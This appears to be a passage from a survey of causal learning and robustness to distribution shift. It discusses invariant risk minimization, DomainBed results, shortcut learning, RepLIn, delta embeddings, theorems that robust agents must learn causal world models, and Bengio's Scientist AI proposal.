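The problem gets worse with nonlinear features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal invariant one on almost all the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor elsewhere. It satisfies the objective almost perfectly because the penalty is computed only on the training data. If the correlations of the environmental features reverse in a new environment, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem shows that such predictors exist, not that gradient descent will find them. It does rule out a guarantee based on the objective alone, and the same argument applies to several proposed alternatives, such as penalizing differences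 in loss between environments.

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, ask more generally when models that agree on every observed condition must also agree on an unseen one. They describe each condition by how it changes the logarithm of the hidden variables' probability density, compared with a reference condition. The relations that connect two models' changes under the observed conditions must also hold under the new one. For example, if we assume that the changes caused by two drugs add up, two models that agree on untreated cells and on each drug alone must also agree on the combination. Without such an assumption, data on the single drugs do not determine what the combination does. Extrapolation thus depends on the assumptions about new conditions built into the model class, and finding something that was constant in training is not enough.

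### DomainBed and well-tuned ordinary training

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods for generalizing to new environments, but had tested them with different networks, data and tuning procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed and used it to compare nine algorithms, including ordinary training and invariant risk minimization, on seven collections of images. One collection, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time, trained on the others, and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

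They concluded that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art. On four collections it slightly exceeded the best published average accuracy:

| Collection | Best earlier result | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Part of this gain came from using larger networks than most earlier studies, and from random changes to the training images such as cropping, recolouring and conversion to greyscale. But the other algorithms in DomainBed had the same advantages. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) notes that the published code and random seeds generate different settings, so they do not reproduce the published numbers exactly. This is a reason to distrust small differences between methods, but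 it does not undermine the overall finding that the methods perform similarly.

The result is weaker evidence about invariance than it might seem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in all the collections except the coloured digits, a new environment changes which images occur but probably not the correct label for a given image. For example, a cartoon of a dog is still labelled as a dog. The correct rule is then the same in every environment, and ordinary training already aims to learn it.

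They also noted that any method with a setting like $\lambda$ faces the problem of choosing it without seeing the test environment. On the coloured digits, choosing the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments favours colour, which scores 85% against 75% for shape. Leaving out one training environment at a time and testing on it also favours colour, which then scores 80% and 90%. Only images from the test environment would favour shape. A user who tunes invariant risk minimization without those images, by either procedure, could therefore end up turning the penalty off.

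### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the robustness claim without learned features. They used 16 prediction tasks with tabular data in areas such as health, employment and education, and each data set covered several domains. For each task, they selected the features that causally influence the target, then compared models restricted to those features with models that used all available features.

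Models trained on all the features were more accurate in every task than models trained only on the causal features, in both the training domain and the new one. The causal-feature models also lost at least as much accuracy between domains. Specialized causal methods did no better than standard models trained on the selected causes.

One reply is that the shifts were too mild. The causal predictor's worst-case guarantee does not imply an advantage when one region or year differs only moderately from another, as the anchor regression example showed. This reply seems correct, but if strong shifts are rare in data of this kind, the worst-case guarantee is seldom worth the loss of accuracy.

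Another reply is that the researchers may have selected the wrong features. They had to judge whether education, for example, causes income or merely accompanies it, and surveys rarely record every cause of an outcome. Nastl and Hardt report that their findings were stable when they allowed for misclassified variables, but missing causes are harder to check for. If an important cause is unrecorded, its effects can serve as a proxy for it, and removing them discards information that may still be valid in the new domain. The study is therefore strong evidence against routinely discarding non-causal features, but weaker evidence about how well a model would predict from a complete set of causes.

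### Shortcuts and the preference for simple features

The digits also pose a problem for the claim that brevity favours causal structure. A rule based on colour is much shorter than one that recognizes digits, so a learner that prefers simple features may choose the wrong one. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut and the tendency to rely on it simplicity bias.

In *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) use data points arranged like a windmill in a plane. One yes-or-no variable, $A$, determines which blades a point lies on, and another, $B$, determines its distance from the centre. The blades are bent, so the boundary for $A$ is much more complicated than the boundary for $B$. Normally $A$ causes $B$ and the two are equal. After an intervention, a coin toss sets $B$.

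A small network, trained on 39,600 ordinary examples and 400 with interventions, had to predict both variables from a point's position. It predicted $A$ correctly for 99.97% of ordinary points but only 58.56% of points after an intervention. It predicted $B$ perfectly in both cases. The position determines both variables exactly, so the network had enough information to predict $A$, but it relied largely on $B$, the simpler variable.

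The usual reply is that a short description has to cover several environments, and that the shortcut then becomes expensive. We can test this on the coloured digits. Suppose there are 10,000 images in each training environment, and we count the bits needed to encode the labels when the images are known. The table leaves out the cost of the rules themselves:

| Rule for predicting the label | Bits for 20,000 labels |
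|---|---|
| Shape | 16,200 |
| Colour, with a separate error rate for each environment | 11,900 |
| Both, with separate error rates | 10,000 |

The second environment makes almost no difference. Encoding an extra error rate for colour adds about 7 bits, whereas predicting from shape instead of colour adds 4,300. The colour rule is also shorter to state than a digit recognizer. The shortest code for the labels alone therefore uses colour, and adding more environments with similarly strong correlations wouldn't change this.

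The reply is stronger if the code also has to describe the colours. A code that follows the process that produced the data predicts the label from the digit's shape and the colour from the label. It needs to describe the relation between shape and label only once for both environments, as in the earlier calculation with two towns. A code that predicts colour from shape, and the label from both, needs new parameters in each environment. With tables of probabilities, the causal code is about 39 bits shorter. A digit recognizer also shortens the combined description of labels and colours by 0.19 bits per image, or about 3,800 bits here, so with enough images it saves more bits than are needed to describe it.

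Even then, the short description gives the learner no reason to ignore colour. It records that the link between shape and label was constant and that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one place and 90% in another. A reasonable forecast for a third place would be about 85%, and a learner with that forecast should keep using colour. Discarding colour requires the further assumption that whatever has varied a little may vary a lot. That assumption comes from worrying about the worst case rather than from preferring short descriptions.

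By contrast, *Causal Regularization* (2019) suggests penalizing complexity more strongly than predictive accuracy alone would justify when the goal is a causal model. The paper warns that this simple recommendation would not solve the hard problems of causal inference. For the digits, it could do harm, because a strong enough penalty would remove the digit recognizer and leave the colour rule.

### Enforcing independence after an intervention

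Sreekumar and Boddeti propose a remedy that uses more causal knowledge than the environment labels. When a coin toss sets $B$, it becomes independent of its cause $A$, so the features for predicting $A$ should then carry no information about $B$. Their method, RepLIn, learns separate features $F_A$ and $F_B$ and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{dep}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dep}} + \lambda_{\text{self}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$$

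The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The second measures statistical dependence between $F_A$ and $F_B$, but only on examples with interventions. Useless features would also be independent, so the third term rewards features for depending on their own variable.

In a linear version of the problem, the best predictor under ordinary training provably gives $B$'s part of the input some weight when predicting $A$, unless all the training data come from interventions. With enough interventional data, adding the independence requirement removes this weight.

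The table compares RepLIn with several methods for robust training by their accuracy in predicting $A$ after an intervention on the windmill data. Resampling shows the network equal amounts of both kinds of data, and GroupDRO gives more weight to environments with larger errors.

| Share of training data from interventions | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.9% | 62.8% | 60.2% |
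| Ordinary training with resampling | 73.7% | 73.6% | 70.2% |
| IRMv1 | 78.2% | 78.6% | 71.8% |
| GroupDRO | 80.1% | 80.4% | 71.9% |
| RepLIn with resampling | 88.5% | 87.9% | 78.4% |

These results favour invariance methods more than DomainBed's do. IRMv1 beats resampled ordinary training by 1.5 to 5 points, and a method that uses the causal graph does better still. The setting also favours these methods much more, because there is a real shortcut, the training data contain the intervention that breaks it, and the test uses the same intervention.

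RepLIn also helped on photographs of faces and on online comments, where Sreekumar and Boddeti created the causal relation by choosing which examples to include. For faces, they made the frequency of each gender depend on smiling, then tested whether a network could recognize a smile once they removed this link. RepLIn's relative loss of accuracy was 4 to 7 percentage points smaller than with ordinary training plus resampling. Maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions highlighted the lips for RepLIn, and hair and hats for the other network.

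Among many networks trained on the windmill data without RepLIn, those with more dependent features tended to have larger drops in accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.81). Every network with a large drop had dependent features, but so did some of the others. Independent features therefore seem sufficient for robustness here, but not necessary.

Using RepLIn requires knowing which examples came from an intervention, which variable it changed and what that variable's causes are. The method also needs a fair amount of interventional data in larger systems. With five variables and half the data from interventions, it typically raised accuracy on $A$ from about 80% to 95%. When 10% or less of the data came from interventions, it did no better than resampling and was often slightly worse.

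### Disentangled features and embeddings of interventions

If each learned coordinate matches one causal variable, a predictor can use the relevant coordinates and leave the rest alone. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, turned this into a measurement. A robot that has to grasp objects needs features for shape and position, and these should not move when only the colour changes. Let $G_I$ be the factors that the features $Z_L$ should capture and $G_J$ the factors that should not matter. The measure is the distance

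$$d\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Z_L \mid do(G_I = g_I)\big],\ \mathbb{E}\big[Z_L \mid do(G_I = g_I,\, G_J = g_J)\big]\Big)$$

which is zero if setting the irrelevant factors leaves the features unchanged on average. If the factors do not cause one another, it is possible to estimate this distance from labelled data without intervening, even when the factors are correlated.

Suter and colleagues report that their score revealed weaknesses in learned representations that existing disentanglement scores did not detect, so a high score on the older measures did not guarantee robust features. Similarly, in a large study by Locatello and colleagues, more disentangled models did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples. Both results mostly concern representations learned without interventions, and there is little theoretical reason to trust such representations.

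Alimisis and Diou (2025), in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, used pairs of images from before and after an action, such as opening a drawer. An encoder $\phi$ turns each image into a vector, and the difference represents the action:

$$\delta = \phi(\text{after}) - \phi(\text{before})$$

The task is to name the action. Anything the action leaves unchanged should cancel in the difference between the scene before and after it. During training, one extra loss term makes these differences more similar when the same action is applied to different objects, and another favours differences with few nonzero entries, following the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis.

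The first test used simulated rooms with one object. The new combinations pair known actions and objects that never occurred together in training, and the new objects belong to classes absent from training. DINO is a large image network trained beforehand without labels.

| Method | Familiar conditions | New combinations | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, DINO | 95% | 34% | 47% |
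| Existing sparsity method, older network | 96% | 47% | 54% |
| Existing sparsity method, DINO | 96% | 34% | 39% |
| Delta embeddings, DINO | 96% | 91% | 75% |

The gain on new combinations is very large. But the sparsity term contributed little to the gain on new objects, where removing it lowered accuracy from 75% to 73%. Removing both extra terms lowered it to 67%, still 20 points above ordinary training. Most of the improvement seems to come from basing the prediction only on the difference between the two images. This builds in the causal assumption that an action changes some things and leaves the rest alone, so the result supports using causal structure. It is weak evidence for a sparsity penalty, especially since the existing sparsity method helped with one network and hurt with the other.

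### Pretraining and varied data

Pretraining large networks on large, varied image collections is a rival explanation for robustness. A model that has seen cows in many places may not need a causal objective to recognize one on a beach. Alimisis and Diou partly test this explanation by combining their method with several pretrained networks, including CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, and MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images. Their most realistic data are kitchen videos, with new objects in the test set.

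| Method | Familiar conditions | New objects | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older network (ResNet) | 42% | 17% | 25 points |
| CLIP | 45% | 24% | 21 points |
| Best earlier object-based method | 52% | 27% | 25 points |
| Delta embeddings, MAE | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Delta embeddings, DINO | 54% | 33% | 21 points |
| Delta embeddings, CLIP | 59% | 34% | 25 points |

Replacing the older network with CLIP added 7 points on new objects, and adding delta embeddings to CLIP added another 10. The choice of pretrained network mattered even more in simulated rooms with several objects. Delta embeddings reached 30% there with MAE, the same as the older network without them, and 48% with CLIP. Pretraining and causal structure both appear to help, and neither made the other unnecessary in these tests.

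The last column of the kitchen results raises doubt about whether either one confers robustness, because the best model loses as many points on new objects as the oldest. The best model is more accurate under the shift mainly because it is more accurate everywhere, much like the models with all features in Nastl and Hardt's comparison. Alimisis and Diou acknowledge that accuracy on real images is still too low for practical use.

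These experiments do not separate the effect of the pretraining data's variety from the effects of its amount or of the networks' size and design. The coloured digits show how variety could help without any special training objective. Suppose we add a third training environment of equal size, in which the colour matches the label only 10% of the time. Over the pooled data, colour is then right 60% of the time and shape still 75%. The best ordinary predictor follows the shape whenever the two conflict, so it is right 75% of the time in all three environments. Training it does not require knowing which environment each image came from.

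Varied data can therefore have the same effect as an invariance penalty, because they contain the interventions that make the shortcut fail. But the variety has to affect the shortcut itself. If colour matched the label in more than 75% of a pooled collection, adding new handwriting styles, paper textures and camera angles would make the digit recognizer more reliable, but the best predictor would still rely on colour.

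## Whether a robust agent must have learned a causal model, from 2024

If varied data can make a network robust without any causal objective, the network may still have learned a causal model, because it could not have become robust without one. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They show that any agent that performs well under a large enough family of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that matter for its task.

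Richens and Everitt point out that an older result, the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state. This function could be a constant, so the theorem doesn't prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, though people often cite it as proof of this. Richens and Everitt's theorem is much more informative, but it needs stronger assumptions.

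### The decision problem

An agent observes some variables, possibly none, and makes a decision $D$. Its utility $U$ depends on the decision and on the environment. Regret is the average utility that the agent's policy $\pi$ loses compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ in the same environment:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

The shifts are local interventions, which replace a variable's value $v$ with $f(v)$, where $f$ does not depend on other variables. Examples are hard interventions, flipping a yes to a no, and moving an object by a fixed distance. The shifts include all such interventions on any number of variables, and all mixtures of them, in which one intervention is drawn at random. The agent knows the mixture but not which intervention was drawn. The shifts also include hiding some of the agent's inputs.

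The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the decision must not affect any environment variable that influences the utility. This holds for labelling a photograph but not for driving a car. Second, there must be no single policy that is best for every distribution of the environment. The variables must also take finitely many values and include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them.

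For almost all decision problems of this kind, the zero-regret policies for all these shifts determine the causal graph and every mechanism upstream of the utility. The exceptions are coincidences, such as a problem in which a variable changes the variance of the utility but never its average.

### A two-action example

The proof shows how to work out the mechanisms from the agent's choices. Suppose the owner of a café in the umbrella town decides each morning, before seeing the weather, whether to put out an umbrella stand. The stand earns 2 on days when umbrellas are open and loses 1 on other days. If umbrellas are open with probability $p$, the stand earns $3p - 1$ on average, so the owner should put it out when $p$ is above 1/3.

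To find out how rain affects umbrellas, we mix two interventions. With probability $q$, something forces it to rain. Otherwise, the town keeps all umbrellas shut. The overall probability of open umbrellas is then $q \times P(\text{umbrellas} \mid do(\text{rain}))$, and an owner without regret starts putting out the stand when this reaches 1/3. If we see the owner switch at $q = 0.37$, we can calculate that

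$$P(\text{umbrellas} \mid do(\text{rain})) = \frac{1}{3 \times 0.37} = 0.9$$

For dry weather, we mix forced dryness with an intervention that opens every umbrella. The owner then switches at $q = 0.74$, which gives a probability of 0.1. Since the two probabilities differ, rain affects umbrellas. If umbrellas caused rain instead, forcing the weather would leave umbrellas open on 34% of days, so mixing either kind of forced weather with shut umbrellas would give the same switching point, 0.98.

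In general, let $\Delta_1$ be the advantage of one action over the other under the intervention we are studying, and $\Delta_0$ its advantage under a comparison intervention that favours the other action. The switching point is

$$q_{\text{crit}} = \frac{1}{1 - \Delta_1/\Delta_0}$$

The utility function gives us $\Delta_0$, so the switching point reveals $\Delta_1$. (The simplified proof in the paper's appendix reverses which action is best on each side of this point, but the full proof has it right.)

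The same method also works for causes further back. If we leave the weather alone and mix the ordinary town with shut umbrellas, the owner switches at 0.98, so umbrellas are normally open on 34% of days. Together with the two probabilities above, this implies that it rains on 30% of days. In the proof for larger systems, we hold the other variables fixed and identify the utility's direct causes first, then their causes, and so on.

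### Agents with some regret

An owner with some regret may switch too early or too late. If the regret can be up to 0.1, the switch can occur anywhere between $q = 0.33$ and $q = 0.41$, and our estimate of the true probability of 0.9 can fall between 0.82 and 1. If the regret is at most 0.01, the estimate lies between 0.89 and 0.91. Richens and Everitt prove that the errors in all the mechanisms grow in proportion to regret when regret is small. Their method may miss arrows whose effects are about as small as these errors, but it never adds a false one.

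They tested the method on 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated an agent that chose at random whenever both actions satisfied the regret bound. When the bound allowed regret of up to 30% of the difference in average utility between the two actions before the shift, the method found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that fairly mediocre agents can reveal causal structure in small systems. Because the agents were simulated rather than trained, the test was not evidence about what training produces.

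Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies after any of these shifts. The agent must know what changed, whereas an invariant predictor applies one rule everywhere, so the two are robust in different senses. On the coloured digits, an agent that knows how misleading colour is in the test images can predict the opposite of what colour suggests and be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for an invariant predictor.

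### What the theorem does not establish

The theorem does not show that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, and in that case the theorem becomes an impossibility result. Data from one distribution generally don't determine the causal direction, so a learner with only such data cannot guarantee low regret under shifts in both features and labels without further assumptions.

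The theorem also does not show how an agent stores its causal knowledge. The claim is that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning we could calculate one from the other. The café owner could satisfy it with a list of the best action for every possible intervention, without any separate representation of rain. Whether this list counts as a causal model is partly a question of wording, but it matters for anyone hoping to find disentangled coordinates inside a network.

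A preference for short descriptions might close this gap. A yes-or-no variable allows four local interventions (leave it alone, flip it, set it to yes or set it to no), so ten variables allow about a million combinations, even without mixtures. Describing the mechanisms takes at most 40 numbers if no variable has more than two causes. A learner with this preference should therefore learn the mechanisms rather than the list, but the theorem doesn't show that the preference is strong enough in neural networks.

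Finally, modest robustness may require very little causal knowledge. Suppose the only shifts are to seasons with more rain than the original 30%. Umbrellas are open on at least 34% of days, so putting out the stand every day is the best policy, and an owner who knows nothing about rain can follow it with no regret. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to reveal less of the causal model. The good results of ordinary networks on mild shifts are therefore not evidence that these networks contain a causal model.

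The most obvious objection was that the first assumption excludes most agents, since their actions usually change the world. Richens and Everitt replied that the assumption mainly simplifies the proof. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, confirmed this by proving a version of the result for agents that affect their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and uses tools. Their algorithm recovers the causal model from optimal policies and can also use causal knowledge that we already have.

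### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal instead. The environment has finitely many states, and an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent observes the state fully and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's success rate on every goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible rate, so $\delta$ is now a relative failure rate.

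The method again looks for the point where a choice switches. Suppose pushing a sticky door opens it 70% of the time. We ask the agent to push it ten times and achieve one of two results: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. The two options begin with different actions, so we can tell from the first action which one the agent has chosen. As we raise $r$, an optimal agent chooses "more than $r$" up to $r = 6$ and "at most $r$" from $r = 7$, so the probability must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, we could narrow the range to 0.694 to 0.704.

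For agents that sometimes fail, the error in the recovered probability $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ satisfies

$$\big|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1 - P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the sticky door, with goals made up of 101 sub-goals, the bound is 0.07 if $\delta = 0.1$ and 0.09 if $\delta = 0.5$. Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as possible must have a decent model if its goals are long. The bound is less informative about rare events, where the error can be much larger than the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy reveals nothing about the probabilities if the agent must achieve its goals with its next action.

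These conditions require less causal knowledge than those of the 2024 theorem. Suppose the state records both rain and umbrellas. To plan, the agent must predict the next state from the current state and its action. Almost any set of such predictions is compatible with a causal arrow in either direction between rain and umbrellas at the same moment. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

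*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case condition with average regret over a specified set of goals and allows agents to choose at random. The proof treats each choice as a bet on one of two options. If one option succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent with a relative regret of 10% can choose the worse option at most 15% of the time. When the two options are nearly equal, choosing the worse one adds little regret, so the choice reveals little about what the agent knows.

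Nayebi also proves that even perfect performance on these goals does not generally reveal counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who recovered with a drug would have recovered without it. If the agent sees only part of the state, its choices may not be enough to infer the transition probabilities, but it still has to remember differences between histories that affect its bets. The agent does not need to represent distinctions that the goals never test.

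*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes another assumption, that the agent is told which task or environment it faces. The agent observes only its own history, so any world model has to be in its memory.

### Extracting models from agents

Both teams propose extracting these models to help people oversee agents that understand their environment better than we do. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience and then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table gives the average error:

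| Maximum goal length used | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The recovered models were fairly accurate, even though every agent failed completely on some goals and the theorem therefore guaranteed nothing. But each agent had learned an explicit model from its experience and used it to plan. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. Estimating the probability of one of five equally likely outcomes from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03, so the method seems to have recovered the agents' own models almost perfectly. This is a good check of the algorithm, but no evidence that agents trained without an explicit model contain one.

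Scaling up the extraction methods will be difficult. According to Nayebi, the number of goals needed grows with the number of actions, the square of the number of states, and $n$, so it is on the order of 200,000 for this small environment and goals of length 100. An environment described by 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, and so about $10^{18}$ pairs of states. The methods also need a list of states or variables to ask about, so they do not solve the problem of finding the right variables.

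An alternative is to look inside the network. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment from 2022 in which Kenneth Li and others trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's activations contained a representation of the board. When the experimenters altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike any in the training data. This is better evidence that a network stores its knowledge in a usable form than the café owner's choices could provide, though Othello is much simpler than most environments.

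Richens and colleagues object that this kind of test risks circular reasoning. The test requires the agent to respond sensibly to interventions on its representation, which by the 2024 theorem nearly amounts to assuming that the agent has a causal model. The objection seems too strong for the Othello experiment, where the sensible responses were observed rather than assumed. It is more convincing when researchers use the same requirement to decide which activations count as a world model.

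## Weighting causal theories by brevity in the Scientist AI proposal, 2025 and 2026

Scientist AI, a research plan led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, aims to train a system to write down causal models, rather than search for one inside a trained agent. Bengio also led the work on the meta-transfer objective. The planned system would have no goals of its own. It would propose causal theories that explain its data, weight each theory by its brevity and fit, and answer questions by averaging over the theories. The plan relies on all three claims: brevity should favour causal structure, interventions in the data should help reveal it, and the resulting theories should hold up when conditions change.

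### Rules with few variables

Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, listed assumptions about the world that they wanted to build into neural networks as inductive biases, which are preferences for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. One assumption is that a sparse graph connects the variables people have words for, so that each rule involves only a few of them. Another is a version of the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, in which most changes in distribution start with one or a few of these variables or their mechanisms.

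The evidence comes from language. The sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" mentions very few variables, yet it predicts the ball's position well. It is very hard to find such a rule for predicting one pixel of an image from three others. People can also often explain what has changed in a situation in a single sentence. These examples are suggestive, but sentences may be short partly because listeners fill in the rest. The rule about the ball fails if there is a table underneath it, so a complete statement would need more variables.

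Goyal and Bengio also doubted that directed graphs without cycles are the right format, because several rules can apply to the same variable and quantities such as voltage and current can cause each other. The graph-sampling method that the Scientist AI plan builds on nevertheless excludes cycles.

### Sampling graphs instead of choosing one

A method that returns a single best graph doesn't show ties, such as the one between the two causal directions in the original umbrella town. A Bayesian method keeps every graph and gives each a probability proportional to its prior times its likelihood. But summing over all the graphs soon becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. Without cycles, there are 3 graphs for two variables, 29,281 for five and about $4 \times 10^{18}$ for ten.

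Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, trained a neural network to draw graphs with approximately the right probabilities without computing this sum. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step and learns to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to a given reward. Here the reward $R(G)$ of a graph is its prior times its likelihood. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023), which extends the approach to the parameters of the mechanisms, describes the procedure:

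1. Start with all the variables and no arrows.
2. Use the network to compute the probability of stopping and the probability of adding each arrow that would not create a cycle.
3. Draw one of these options at random. If it is an arrow, add it and return to step 2.
4. If it is to stop, output the graph.

Training adjusts the network until the following condition holds for every graph $G$ and every graph $G'$ that has one more arrow:

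$$R(G')\,P_B(G \mid G')\,P(\text{stop} \mid G) = R(G)\,P(G' \mid G)\,P(\text{stop} \mid G')$$

Here $P(G' \mid G)$ is the probability of adding the arrow. $P_B(G \mid G')$ is a fixed backward probability, for example one divided by the number of arrows in $G'$.

To see why this gives the right probabilities, let $F(G) = R(G)/P(\text{stop} \mid G)$. Dividing the condition by both stopping probabilities gives

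$$F(G)\,P(G' \mid G) = F(G')\,P_B(G \mid G')$$

The backward probabilities add up to 1, so summing over the graphs $G$ that lead to $G'$ gives $F(G') = \sum_G F(G)\,P(G' \mid G)$. The frequencies with which the procedure visits each graph satisfy the same equation, so they are proportional to $F$. The procedure therefore stops at $G$ with probability proportional to $F(G)\,P(\text{stop} \mid G)$, which equals $R(G)$.

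For example, suppose the reward is 1 for no arrow between rain and umbrellas, 6 for an arrow from rain to umbrellas and 3 for the reverse arrow. The network should stop immediately with probability 0.1, add the first arrow with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3. The condition holds for the first arrow because $6 \times 1 \times 0.1 = 1 \times 0.6 \times 1$.

The earlier records from the original town and the wet season favoured the causal direction by about 180 to 1, so a well-trained sampler given those records would draw that direction more than 99% of the time. Deleu and colleagues tested their method on simulated and real data and showed that it can also use data from interventions.

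### The brevity prior and the cost of computation

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed moving from graphs over a fixed list of variables to theories about the world in general. Each theory is a causal model whose variables are statements in natural or formal language. A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to state it, as in Solomonoff's proposal. A neural network called the inference machine learns to answer questions by approximating the average prediction of all the theories.

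The brevity prior favors short theories but doesn't limit the size of the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues expect science to resemble Go, whose rules fit on a page but which takes a large network to play well. A theory takes few bits to state, so relatively little real data should be enough to identify it. The inference machine can then train on as much simulated data as the available computers can produce.

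The Scientist AI proposal also predicts a second pressure, towards theories that need less computation. This pressure comes from approximation errors, so nobody has to add it to the training objective. To score a theory, the system has to estimate how probable the theory makes the data, which means summing over all the hidden explanations the data leave open. Suppose only one in a million of a theory's possible hidden explanations makes the data likely, and the inference machine can check 1,000 of them. If it picks them at random, it has a 0.1% chance of finding the right one, so it will almost always underestimate the likelihood. The theory then loses posterior probability even if it is true.

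Bengio and colleagues explain why a Scientist AI would use chemistry and biology as well as quantum physics. The equations of quantum physics are short and general, but the inference machine could not use them to work out what a large molecule does. An approximate chemical theory makes usable predictions within its domain, so it would score higher there.

This explanation is in tension with the proposal's claim that the system's answers converge to the correct Bayesian probabilities as computing power grows. A better approximation means a smaller penalty, so the preference for theories at a convenient level of detail should weaken as the answers improve.

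### From short theories to causal ones

The formula favours sparse graphs, as the plan expects, because mechanisms with few causes usually have short descriptions. A probability table for a yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no causes contains 4 numbers, while one with five such causes contains 32. At 5 bits per number, the three extra causes add 140 bits to the theory's description, so including them lowers the theory's posterior probability unless they shorten the description of the data by more than that.

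Bengio and colleagues expect more than sparsity from favouring succinct hypotheses. They write that it encourages disentangled causal structures, "especially when data distributions shift through interventions", and that related research has shown increased robustness to distribution changes. The passage connects brevity, interventions and robustness, but this connection does not follow from the formula. The argument requires interventions, because without them a sparse graph can tie with its reversal, and the shortest model can even have the wrong variables, as with the two adjoining rooms.

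The Scientist AI proposal cites the meta-transfer paper as part of its evidence for robustness, but that paper's finding of faster adaptation does not always hold when the change is to the effect rather than the cause. Fast adaptation also does not show that a model predicts well before it adapts.

Writing theories in words could help with finding the right variables. A neural network may represent a mixture of a robot's position and a ball's position as easily as the two positions themselves, but the mixture takes longer to describe in English. Natural language supplies variables that people have already found useful, so its advantage comes from prior human knowledge as well as brevity. It helps less where nobody has found the right concepts yet, and it doesn't exclude misleading variables with short names, such as the average temperature of two rooms.

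### Truth as a hidden cause of what people write

Most text records what people said, which may be false. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to rewrite the training data so that every record is either a factual observation, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or a communication act. A communication act reports that a named source made a statement, without implying that the statement is true. The truth of the statement is a hidden variable, which the system must consider as a possible cause whenever it explains why the source made it. The paper sets requirements for the rewriting but does not give an algorithm for it.

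Its Assumption 4.10 is that, with enough data, the most probable causal models typically give these factual variables a central role. The argument is that factual variables help compress the data, because a single fact can explain statements by many people in many contexts, whereas a model that contains only statements has to account for each context separately.

Suppose that half of all compounds are poisonous, and that 40 sources each include a statement about whether a given compound is poisonous. Each statement is correct 90% of the time, independently of the others. A theory with no shared cause needs 1 bit to encode each statement, or 40 bits per compound. A theory with a hidden variable for whether the compound is poisonous needs 1 bit for the variable's value and 0.47 bits for each statement, or about 20 bits per compound. For 1,000 compounds, the hidden variable saves about 20,000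 bits, which is far more than it takes to describe that variable.

This calculation shows that a shared cause shortens the description, but not that the shared cause is the truth. If the sources were repeating a textbook, each with 90% accuracy, a variable for the textbook's claim would save the same 20 bits per compound. Other data, such as measurements, are needed to tell these two explanations apart.

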